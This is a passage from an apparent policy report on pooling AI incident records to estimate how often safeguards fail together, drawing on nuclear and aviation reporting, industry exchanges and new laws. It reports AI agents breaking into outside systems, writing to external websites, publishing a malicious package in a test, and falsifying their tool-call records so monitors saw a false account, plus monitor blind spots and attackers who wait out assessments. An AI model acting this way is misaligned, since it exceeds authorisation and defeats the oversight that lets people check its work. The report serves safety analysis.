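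The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are drafting a standard with 36 data elements. Garris gives October 2027 as the target date in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. The draft defines an incident as an event that results or can result in harm, which includes near misses. If developers reported near misses under this definition, the records would contain more cases in which one safeguard failed and another caught the problem. However, the draft does not specify who must report an incident, when, or to whom.

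These standards could make definitions consistent, records easier to combine and causes easier to compare. ISO could also still add fields to its draft for the state of each safeguard and the size of the group of safeguards it belongs to. But incident forms can't measure exposure or establish completeness, because a group that never fails produces no incident reports. An AI standard would need a second form for regular reports on each group of safeguards, like ICDE's records of component groups.

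## Confidentiality and incentives when the contributors are competitors

A developer that filled in such a form honestly would show its rivals how heavily customers use its products, and would show regulators and opposing lawyers when and why its safeguards failed. Nuclear and aviation authorities have dealt with similar fears. ICDE, the nuclear data exchange, gets complete records by restricting who can read them. American aviation authorities get candid reports by removing names and waiving some penalties, but these reports can't be used to measure how often failures happen.

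### Access in return for complete records

ICDE divides its material into three levels of confidentiality. Anyone can read its public reports. Working documents, such as agreements and procedures, are open only to the steering group and to people working on the project in the member countries. The event database is proprietary, and only organisations named in the project's terms and conditions can use it.

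A country gains access to the database by contributing to it. In an example from Chatri and colleagues, a country that submits all its experience with emergency diesel generators from 1990 to 2010 can read every member's diesel records for those years, no matter how few reactors it has or failures it reports.

Under ICDE's rule, a country gains nothing by padding its submission with trivial faults, and reporting an embarrassing failure doesn't reduce its access. If ICDE instead gave out one record for each record submitted, any country could gain by padding, and a country with reliable plants would learn little.

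Small contributors benefit most. A country with four of the 202 reactors would gain the records of 198 others, while a country with 90 would gain the records of 112. The same rule in an AI pool would let a small developer read about the failures of much larger rivals after contributing a tiny share of the exposure. Nuclear regulators can accept this imbalance because they don't compete for customers.

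Regulators also handle most of the exchange in ICDE. The law requires plants to report many failures to them, so ICDE is partly a voluntary exchange of data that governments required plants to provide. AI developers would be handing over their own records.

ICDE members can see one another's records, but outsiders can't. This protection is enough for regulators, but an AI developer would probably worry most about the other members. The secrecy also limits outside researchers, who can read that 36 of 394 diesel events were complete failures but can't check how analysts coded any of them.

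### NASA's reporting system

The US Federal Aviation Administration began a confidential safety reporting programme in 1975 but soon concluded that pilots and air traffic controllers would be more open with an agency that couldn't punish them. NASA has therefore run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude can send NASA a report. NASA returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, as proof of submission. NASA's analysts remove the names of people and companies and make dates and times less precise before adding the report to a public database.

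The immunity is limited. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still find the pilot at fault. However, it waives the fine or licence suspension if the violation was inadvertent, the pilot reported it within ten days, and the FAA has not found another violation in the past five years. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of those to the authorities with names attached.

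NASA warns users of its aviation incident database not to infer from it how common a problem is. NASA receives thousands of reports of altitude deviations a year, but these might be more than half of all deviations or only a small fraction, so the count shows only the minimum number that occurred.

The waiver probably makes the sample less representative, because a pilot has more reason to report a violation than a fault that broke no rule. If an AI pool offered similar immunity, developers might report the joint failures that could get them into trouble but not the single failures that another safeguard caught, which would make the estimated alpha factor too high.

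Removing names from incident reports protects pilots better than it would protect AI developers. The United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a few companies could be the subject of a report about an advanced model that broke into a software platform.

Competing airlines share data through another FAA programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, combines flight data and staff reports from many airlines. An airline can compare its rate of unstable landing approaches, for example, with the average, but can't see another airline's rate. Because the flight data include uneventful flights, MITRE can calculate how often problems occur per flight. The programme seems a better precedent for AI developers than NASA's system, since developers also keep automatic records of runs in which nothing went wrong.

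### The Frontier Model Forum

The main channel between leading AI developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists:

- vulnerabilities, such as techniques for getting past a model's safeguards
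- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, still found it unclear how members were using the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols. It gives no figures and doesn't name the contributing firms.

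Members have also shared information about outsiders who copy their models by training on their outputs, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This shows that competitors will cooperate against a common adversary, but it is weaker evidence that they would share records of their own mistakes.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, which people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous, usually voluntary, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority after a specific event, usually because a law requires it. The brief recommends that sharing information should not trigger a duty to report it, because that would make companies share less.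 It also recommends voluntary channels for near misses and other minor events.

Near misses provide some of the single failures needed to estimate an alpha factor, so the forum could be a good place to share them. Its agreement lets members use shared information for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. One is safety research, which could plausibly include a study of joint failures. But none of the three kinds of information the agreement covers clearly includes exposure data or routine failures that another safeguard caught, so members would probably have to extend it.

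### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026, a broader group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft for a more detailed system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The chipmaker Nvidia had launched the alliance a week earlier. Contributors from Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face wrote the first version, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July.

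Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the main triggers for reporting. Members would report any case in which an AI system accesses an outside system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission. They would also report some near misses. Members would have to report an incident even if the model believed its environment was simulated, so Anthropic's incidents would have qualified.

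The proposed deadlines, including one from Cybersecurity Dive, are:

| Deadline | What the member would do |
| --- | --- |
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers whose data were credibly exposed |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate |
| 90 days | Report progress on fixing the problem |

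According to THE Journal's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moving Under Linux Foundation* (2026), members would also preserve evidence, including prompts, tool calls, logs, configurations, approvals, credentials, outside software, and the versions of the model and its safeguards. Reviewers would ask whether a cloud, testing, data or tool provider had undermined the controls a company relied on, which is the right question to ask about the incidents in Irregular's environment.

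An analyst could use this evidence to fill in most of a minimum record for an event, including the coupling factor. The evidence would not provide the exposure or the number of components that had the same weakness but didn't fail.

The alliance soon had more than 120 members, but SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. In September, The Stack's *Nvidia moves open security alliance to Linux Foundation* still described Anthropic and OpenAI as outside it. Members could report incidents involving these companies' models, but they would usually lack the developer's logs.

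An Nvidia executive told Axios that the designers had modelled SAFE on NASA's system. However, the draft lacks that system's legal protection because it offers no safe harbour. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity*, an unsigned commentary, points out that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the evidence a company preserved for SAFE. Another Nvidia executive reported "very little pushback" from companies, but those with the most to disclose may be the least likely to join.

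The Linux Foundation took over governance of the Open Secure AI Alliance on 2 September. At that time, the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* still presented SAFE as a request for comments, so SAFE was a proposal rather than a working exchange.

### Reporting required by law

Laws can require reluctant developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report incidents, according to the news site The Paypers.

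| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality and pooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, major property damage or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets but can exchange information with other authorities, including some foreign ones |
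| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents: mainly deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from public-records requests; the office publishes anonymised totals each year from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The office publishes an annual report |

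Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, is similar to the New York and California laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could in principle check whether a developer's incident records are complete, a check that none of the reporting duties provides by itself.

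The laws set their reporting thresholds by harm, which limits what authorities can pool. The test-environment incidents of 2026 are not known to have killed or injured anyone, so California probably would not have required a report on any of them. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches might have applied, but The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

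Single failures that another safeguard caught are even further from the thresholds. The European code comes closest to covering them, but only after a serious incident. The developer's report must then include a root-cause analysis, covering any safeguards that failed or were circumvented, and relevant patterns such as data on near misses.

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The law doesn't require exposure figures in these summaries, but regulators could build on this duty, since a regular report is a better place for those figures than an incident form.

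Authorities that combined their reports would also have to remove duplicates. A developer might report one serious incident to New York after three days, to Brussels after five and to California after fifteen. Its understanding of the cause might change in the meantime, as Anthropic's did between July and September. The Frontier Model Forum warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable accounts. The European code addresses this by requiring updates and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Analysts should classify the incident from the final report.

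### Fear of enforcement and lawsuits

Companies that disclosed incidents in 2026 soon faced official questions about them. In October, CBS News reported that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer-protection investigation that began that summer. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents and safeguards. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

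The FTC might have investigated without the disclosures, and regulators have good reason to examine AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems. But a company lawyer deciding whether to approve the next voluntary report will notice that the investigation followed the disclosures. A coded record is especially risky because "inadequate procedure" in the root-cause field could become evidence in a negligence case.

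Developers also take a risk when they don't report incidents. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation of its law, and a hidden incident may look worse when it comes out. These penalties encourage developers to report what the law covers, but not near misses.

Full immunity would be hard to defend, because people harmed by an AI system need to be able to find out what happened and seek compensation. Immunity with the FAA's exceptions might not cover the most informative incidents of 2026, since unauthorised access to a computer can be a crime.

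American hospitals have a narrower protection that might suit AI better. Under a 2005 law, they can send reports to approved patient safety organisations, and courts generally can't order them to hand over those reports or the resulting analysis. The law doesn't protect the patient's original medical record in this way. An equivalent rule for AI could protect the coded record and the analysts' discussion of it, while investigators and injured people kept their normal access to the logs.

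In June 2026, the forum's director asked Congress for legal clarity on when the public could obtain sensitive information that companies had volunteered to the government (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The director also asked what companies can share with each other under competition and export-control law.

### Competition law

Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter useful cooperation on safety. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help determine whether and how companies can work together on safety standards.

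Competitors in the United States now have less official guidance on collaborating with each other. The Department of Justice and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024 and asked for comments on the subject in February 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*. The American Action Forum, a policy institute, notes that the agencies have also withdrawn a 1993 health care policy that other industries used as a guide to exchanging information.

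That policy had a "safety zone" for surveys of prices and costs. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, with none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The Frontier Model Forum's six members could meet the five-contributor minimum, but they would exceed the one-quarter limit if one of them handled 40 per cent of the requests.

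Antitrust law restricts information sharing between competitors to stop them from coordinating prices, and a count of failed classifiers is much less useful for that than price data. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The Frontier Model Forum also reports that its members have shared information while complying with antitrust law. The legal risk of sharing descriptions of failures is probably modest, although companies are uncertain about it.

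Exposure data, such as monthly request counts, are more sensitive because they reveal how fast a competitor's business is growing. A neutral body could collect these figures and return only a pooled failure rate. Joint decisions based on the data could also lead to disputes. If the data showed that one testing contractor had caused several incidents and the pool's members agreed to stop hiring it, the contractor might call this a boycott. The pool could more safely publish its findings and let each company decide for itself.

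The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, has asked the agencies to create clear safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Any safe harbour would need limits, because companies could otherwise use a safety forum to discuss prices or release dates. The forum's restrictions on how members can use information are a reasonable starting point for those limits.

### Details that attackers could use

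An AI developer that publishes a technique for getting past its classifier may help attackers use it against other developers, whereas a nuclear plant can publish the cause of a stuck valve without making other valves more likely to stick. Attackers would have even more reason to target a pooled database, because it would show which techniques work on several developers' systems.

Statistical analysts need to know only whether the same attack technique defeated two safeguards, which an identification number can show. The pool could therefore store working attacks separately and give access only to the engineers who fix the weaknesses. The people coding the incidents would still need to see enough to confirm that two attacks were the same.

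### Re-identification in a small pool

Removing company names from a total doesn't hide much if only a few companies contributed. If two developers report a total of seven joint failures, the one that reported three knows that the other reported four.

Adding members to the pool does not always hide each developer's failure count. Suppose three developers had 90, 7 and 3 failures, and the pool publishes the total of 100. The developer with seven can subtract its own count and learn that the other two had 93 between them. If it knows that the third had few, it can estimate the largest count at 93, which is only about 3 per cent too high. Members can also compare successive releases. If five developers had 40 failures and the total for the same period rises to 46 when a sixth joins, the newcomer had six.

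Competitors may be able to recover failure counts from a published alpha factor, even if the counts are withheld. Analysts also need the factor's uncertainty, and the mean and interval of a beta distribution are enough to recover its two parameters. In the pump example, subtracting the published prior from those parameters would leave 7.25 double failures and about 455 single ones. In a pool of two, each member could then subtract its own counts to find the other's.

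Cryptography can hide each developer's count while the group calculates the total. Suppose three developers have 3, 5 and 2 failures. The first adds a secret random number, such as 1,000, and passes on 1,003. The second adds its 5 and passes on 1,008, and the third adds its 2 and returns 1,010. The first subtracts 1,000 and announces a total of 10. None of them has seen another's count, but any two could combine their figures to work out the third's. This method also can't show whether the developers counted failures in the same way.

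Adding random noise to the published figures distorts small counts proportionally more than large ones. A standard setting adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4, which makes it hard to tell whether any one event is in the data. That much noise hardly affects a count of 455 single failures, but it could double a count of two joint failures or reduce it to almost zero. Hiding a developer's whole contribution would take much more noise.

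Descriptions can reveal more than numbers. After the summer of 2026, anyone who followed the news could match "a model published a malicious software package during a test" to Anthropic. A pool of AI developers probably can't promise real anonymity. It could more realistically limit who reads the records and what they can do with them, as ICDE does, and tell members plainly what others could infer.

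### Voluntary, mandatory and third-party systems

Supporters of voluntary sharing argue that it depends on trust, which legal penalties can destroy. Meserole's testimony recommends strengthening existing channels because building on established relationships would be faster than creating new institutions. A voluntary system can also handle minor events that would overwhelm a regulator. But companies choose what to contribute, which makes the system weaker for estimating failure rates.

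Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, all members of the forum, are reportedly planning a stronger industry body. They hope to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarising that report, says the body would set rules for how developers report safety incidents and would accredit independent auditors. Some people in the industry worry that the body could make it harder for competitors, particularly developers of open models, to enter the market.

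*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the founders of the planned authority have taken FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers, as a model. But most brokerage firms that deal with the public must join FINRA, and a government agency supervises it. A voluntary AI body could require complete records from its members, but a developer that objected could leave.

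The argument for mandatory reporting is that the companies with the worst records have the most reason to stay out of a voluntary pool. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in 2025 by experts whom the state's governor convened, favours mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. The forum counters that broad or vague duties would bury important reports among trivial ones and lead companies to interpret the rules differently.

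Third-party reporting systems can connect people who would otherwise each see only part of a problem. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, describe FLARE-AI, which lets anyone report a flaw in a general-purpose AI system and is meant to send the report to everyone who needs it. They point out that people often tell only one developer about a flaw that affects every developer. Reports sent through FLARE-AI could reveal failures that developers share, but an outsider rarely knows which internal safeguards held. In July 2026 FLARE-AI was still a demonstration that delivered reports to a few organisations.

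*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* examines reporting in nine safety-critical settings and distinguishes whether a report is mandatory from whether a regulator receives it. NASA's system is voluntary and does not send reports to the regulator, while the state and European AI laws make reporting mandatory and send reports to public authorities. A law could also require developers to send complete records to a neutral body that has no power to punish them. This looks like the best combination for estimating shared failures, because the data would be complete without every near miss going to an enforcement agency. The records would still need protection against subpoenas, or the enforcement agency could demand them.

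### METR as a neutral coder

METR is the most obvious candidate to try this on a small scale. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as four outside organisations that would work inside the company. METR could therefore apply the same coding rules to both companies' incidents and recognise a shared cause that neither company could see alone.

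Six people could not code every incident. If there are 20,000 internal incidents and each takes half an hour, coding them all once would take 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of one person's work. Having a second person code each incident independently would double that. METR could reduce the work by coding every suspected joint failure but only a random sample of the single failures, then scaling up the sample results. A 5 per cent sample of 19,000 single failures would contain 950 incidents, enough to estimate the denominator well if the companies' lists are complete.

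Both companies would have to agree. OpenAI's assessors each work within an agreed scope, and access to study one company's safety doesn't automatically include permission to combine the results with a competitor's. With only two contributors, almost any useful result would reveal something about one company to the other. If METR published that the same cause had disabled safeguards at both companies, each would learn about a failure at the other. Adding a third and fourth developer would make the pool more useful and somewhat safer to join.

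METR could also become less neutral, because an organisation that helped write the reporting rules would not be ideal for judging whether they worked. In its summary, Wallstreetcn lists METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser to the planned standards authority, but adds that the founding companies had not yet approached some of the people on the list.

The companies retain some control over what METR publishes. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay of a few months would do little harm to an estimate of the annual failure rate, but it could be serious if other developers were exposed to the same fault and needed a warning.

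Even a narrow redaction could remove the most important part of a record. A contractor's name or a software version may be confidential, but it may also be the coupling factor. METR could replace such details with codes, so readers could see that incidents 14 and 22 involved the same contractor without learning which one. For that to work, both companies would have to agree in advance that they could redact names and technical details but not codes, counts or exposure.

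## Estimating shared failure rates from few developers and changing models

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers agree to pool complete records and let an outside organisation code them. Each developer uses safeguards in pairs, and in one year they together log 400 events in which at least one safeguard of a pair failed. Both failed in 12 of these events, so the alpha factor α_2 is 12 / 400, or 0.03.

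| Developer (invented) | Failure events | Joint failures | Own α_2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 160 | 3 | 0.019 |
| B | 110 | 6 | 0.055 |
| C | 70 | 2 | 0.029 |
| D | 40 | 1 | 0.025 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 400 | 12 | 0.030 |

Developer E saw no joint failures in 20 events, but this is weak evidence that its safeguards never fail together. If its true alpha factor were 0.03, it would still have a 54 per cent chance of seeing none. From its own records, E can exclude only values above about 0.14 at the 95 per cent confidence level. The pooled records give a range of about 0.016 to 0.052, if the developers are alike and their events are independent.

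A count of zero can mislead even in a controlled experiment. In *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026), a random process with a known 1-in-70 chance of completing one kind of task completed none of 256 such tasks. Resampling the observed results, a common way to estimate uncertainty, could not show that success was possible, because there were no successes to resample.

### Selective reporting

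Now suppose the developers report 90 per cent of their joint failures, which are hard to hide, but only 10 per cent of their single failures, which harmed nobody. The pool receives about 10.8 joint failures and 38.8 single ones, so the estimate is 10.8 / 49.6, or about 0.22, which is seven times too high.

Reporting of this kind multiplies the apparent odds of a joint failure by the ratio of the two reporting rates, here nine. An analyst who knew the ratio could divide the odds by it and recover the true alpha factor of 0.03. But no one can estimate the ratio from the reports alone, because fully reported failures with a true alpha factor of 0.22 would look the same.

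Published AI incidents are a selective sample. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), OpenAI says its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs". In September 2026, the company acknowledged that it had not disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki.

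Mengesha, Owen and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that trends are more reliable than absolute numbers, because a stable bias affects both periods. In the invented pool, if the true alpha factor doubled and reporting stayed the same, the estimate would rise from 0.22 to 0.36, which is at least the right direction. But if the only change were that developers began to report 30 per cent of their single failures, the estimate would fall to about 0.08, although nothing had become safer. A new reporting law could easily cause such a change in reporting.

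An audit can correct the estimate without guessing the reporting rates. If an auditor examines a random tenth of all runs and finds 39 single failures, there were probably about 390 in total. With 11 reported joint failures, the alpha factor is 11 / (390 + 11), or 0.027. Given chance variation in the number of single failures sampled, it could range from roughly 0.020 to 0.038. The sample would contain only about one joint failure, so the auditor would have to search for unreported ones separately, perhaps by tracing outside complaints back to the logs.

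Automatic logging also takes the choice away from the developer, but it can bias the estimate the other way, because the monitor that creates the log may be one of the safeguards. If the log captures every failure of one safeguard alone but misses half of the joint failures because nothing raised an alarm, the estimate is 6 / 394, or 0.015.

OpenAI has checked its automatic monitor against reports from employees. The trade publication IT Brief UK reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, and others that they had not. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate alerts, many during deliberate tests, and no real session triggered the most severe alert.

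Employees and the monitor could still have overlooked the same failures. Even with a perfect monitor, a rate of one severe event in ten million sessions could still produce none in, say, 30 million sessions. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that if more than a billion people ran agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure probability could produce many failures.

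Monitoring that covers nearly all traffic can still miss serious failures if they occur in the part it doesn't cover. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic, but the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The agents in that incident also learned to falsify the record of their tool calls, so the transcripts no longer matched what they had done. At Anthropic, METR found that internal monitoring missed all calls to subagents (agents that another agent starts).

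The order of the safeguards can also leave failures out of the log. Suppose a classifier screens every request and a monitor sees only what the classifier lets through. When the classifier blocks a request, nobody learns whether the monitor would have missed it. If half of the 388 single failures are monitor failures that go unrecorded for this reason, the log contains only 194 single failures and 12 joint ones, and the estimate rises to 0.058. Developers could correct this by running the monitor, in isolation, on a random sample of blocked requests.

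*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) describes the same problem in robots. When an operator takes over, we don't learn how the run would have ended without them. If 5 of 10,000 runs end in harm and operators stop another 45, the share that would have ended in harm without intervention is between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent.

### What to divide by

Analysts multiply the alpha factor by a failure probability, and estimating that probability depends on exposure. Chatri and colleagues advise caution when the probability and the alpha factor come from different sources. An analyst who combined the pool's alpha factor of 0.03 with a miss rate from a public benchmark would probably be mixing two definitions of failure.

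Developers could measure exposure in requests, tasks, agent-hours or adversarial attempts. Suppose developer A mainly runs a chatbot and developer B mainly runs agents that work for hours. With invented exposures for the same year, their joint failure rates compare as follows:

| Exposure | A (3 joint failures) | B (6 joint failures) | B's rate relative to A's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests | 300 million | 100 million | 6 times |
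| Tasks | 100 million | 5 million | 40 times |
| Agent-hours | 3 million | 12 million | Half |
| Adversarial attempts | 600,000 | 400,000 | 3 times |

B looks much worse than A per task but better per hour, and all of these figures are correct. The right unit depends on how the safeguards fail. A classifier may misjudge any request, so its failure rate is best measured per request. Hours are a better unit for a setting that someone may change by accident at any time, because the risk grows with time rather than traffic. For deliberate attacks, the number of attempts is the closest equivalent to what the nuclear industry calls demands.

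Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and a run may offer none. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted malicious instructions where AI agents might come across them. One model, Qwen3.5 122B-A10B, failed in 10 per cent of all runs, but in 22 per cent of those in which it read the instructions. An agent that seldom reads outside material can have a low failure rate per run without being better at resisting attacks.

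Adversarial attempts are the hardest to count. A developer knows only about those it detects, and an attack that gets past every safeguard may look like an ordinary request. The developer also has to log how both safeguards responded to the same attempt. Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish between attacking each safeguard separately and using one prompt to get past all of them. Two safeguards may each be vulnerable to the same kind of request even if no single prompt gets past both.

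When no direct count exists, analysts can use a proxy. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses miles driven for autonomous cars, and for deepfakes it uses an estimate based on how many people have bookmarked the main open-source programs. Miles track opportunities for harm much more closely than bookmarks do. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude. An AI incident pool could avoid most of this guesswork by collecting several measures from each developer and matching them to the type of failure.

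### Partial pooling

Using the pool's average of 0.03 for all five developers may ignore real differences between them, while using each developer's own figure would give E an alpha factor of zero. Partial pooling is a compromise in which a hierarchical model gives each developer its own alpha factor, drawn from a common distribution that the analyst estimates from all the records. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (2020) describes the advantage as borrowing strength across groups with limited data.

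Suppose the common distribution is beta, with a mean of 0.03 and the weight of 100 earlier events, 3 of them joint. The estimate is then (3 + 0) / (100 + 20), or 0.025, for E and (3 + 6) / (100 + 110), or 0.043, for B. E's upper limit falls from 0.14 to about 0.05.

The weight reflects how similar the developers are. A large weight means their true alpha factors are close together, so each estimate should depend mostly on the pooled data.

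| Weight of the common distribution | Standard deviation between developers | A | B | E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 events | 0.031 | 0.021 | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| 100 events | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.043 | 0.025 |
| 1,000 events | 0.005 | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.029 |

Records from five developers give little evidence about which row is right. The invented records are only about six times as probable when all five have an alpha factor of exactly 0.03 as when the weight is 30. For a sixth developer with no records, the 95 per cent upper limit on the alpha factor is about 0.04 with a weight of 1,000 and 0.09 with a weight of 30.

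More data from the same five companies would help only up to a point. Even if analysts knew each developer's true rate, and the rates followed a normal distribution, the real spread in rates across developers could be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the spread they calculated. With fifty developers, the range would be about 0.8 to 1.25 times.

Some of ICDE's diesel and pump data sets showed significant statistical inhomogeneity, or differences in failure rates too large to be chance, so analysts shouldn't assume that the spread between contributors is small. Chatri and colleagues list possible reasons, including design, maintenance, monitoring and national reporting rules. The averages were still similar to other published estimates, so a plausible average doesn't show that the contributors are alike. Safeguards probably differ more between AI developers than pumps do between two countries.

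The NRC's 1998 guidelines mention a hierarchical model as one way to represent differences between plants. Ma and colleagues explain that the NRC's analysts chose another approach, which usually gives a wider distribution. A wide distribution would be the safer choice for AI too, at least until the pool has more members. Analysts should also separate developers with known differences before pooling their data. For example, if B relies on two AI monitors and E on a monitor and a fixed filter, they belong in different groups.

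### From two safeguards to four

Suppose a sixth developer has four safeguards and wants to use the pool's 12 joint failures, all from groups of two. It has to map them up, and the result depends on ρ, the probability that a shared cause disables each safeguard it reaches:

| Assumption | Complete failures of four safeguards |
| --- | --- |
| ρ = 0.1 | 0.12 |
| ρ = 0.5, the NRC's maximum | 3 |
| Every event was a lethal shock | 12 |

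The same 12 events can therefore count as almost no complete failures or as 12. More events from pairs wouldn't resolve this, because analysts can't estimate ρ from pairs.

Yang's experiment gives a rough value of ρ for AI reviewers. Three Anthropic models reviewed 560 harmful actions. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, exactly two of the models missed 44 of the actions, and all three missed 32. The formula for groups of three gives 3 × 32 / (44 + 3 × 32), or about 0.69. With that value, the pool's 12 joint failures would count as between five and six complete failures of four safeguards.

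An additional safeguard that works differently can do much better than this. In the same data, GPT-5.5, a reviewer model from another company, caught 13 of the 32 actions that all three Anthropic models had missed. A filter using fixed text-matching rules then caught 17 of the remaining 19. But the filter was not a strong safeguard on its own, because it missed 53 per cent of the harmful actions in areas its rules were not written for, such as cloud permissions.

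An added safeguard is comparable to another pump if it does the same job as the existing safeguards, is exposed to the same causes of failure, and still has a fair chance of surviving them. A third AI reviewer with a different training history might meet these conditions. If it does, analysts can use a value of ρ measured on similar reviewers.

A shared flaw acts as a lethal shock if the way it works makes every safeguard in the group certain to fail. In OpenAI's incident, for example, every monitor that relied only on the falsified tool records would have received the same false account, so a tenth such monitor would have added no protection. A network barrier that blocks the action itself doesn't depend on those records. The event is therefore lethal for a group of monitors that rely only on the records, but not for every group of four safeguards. ICDE's draft guidance requires analysts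 to check for lethal shocks before mapping up, and an AI incident record would need enough technical detail for that check.

Mapping down is unreliable when safeguards differ in kind, just as it is for pumps in different rooms. Suppose two AI monitors in a group of four safeguards failed while the other two safeguards, both fixed filters, kept working. A developer with only two such monitors would probably have seen both fail, while one with only two such filters would have seen no failures. Analysts should match safeguards by type wherever the records allow.

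### Attackers who adapt and models that notice tests

All these calculations assume that a safeguard has a stable probability of failing. That assumption is more reasonable for a pump than for a safeguard against attackers, who can learn when checks happen and wait until they are over.

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, proves that passing a test need not limit what happens afterwards. The attacker in the proof leaves the system alone during the assessment, can tell when it has ended, and keeps access. The expected number of additional failures is then at least

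H × (v − p) × c

where H is the number of uninspected tasks after the test, v is the failure probability under attack, p is the ordinary failure probability, and c is the probability that an unattacked system passes. If H is 1,000, v is 0.5, p is 0 and c is 0.95, the attacker can cause 475 failures on average. A stricter test does not reduce this number unless it also stops unattacked systems from passing.

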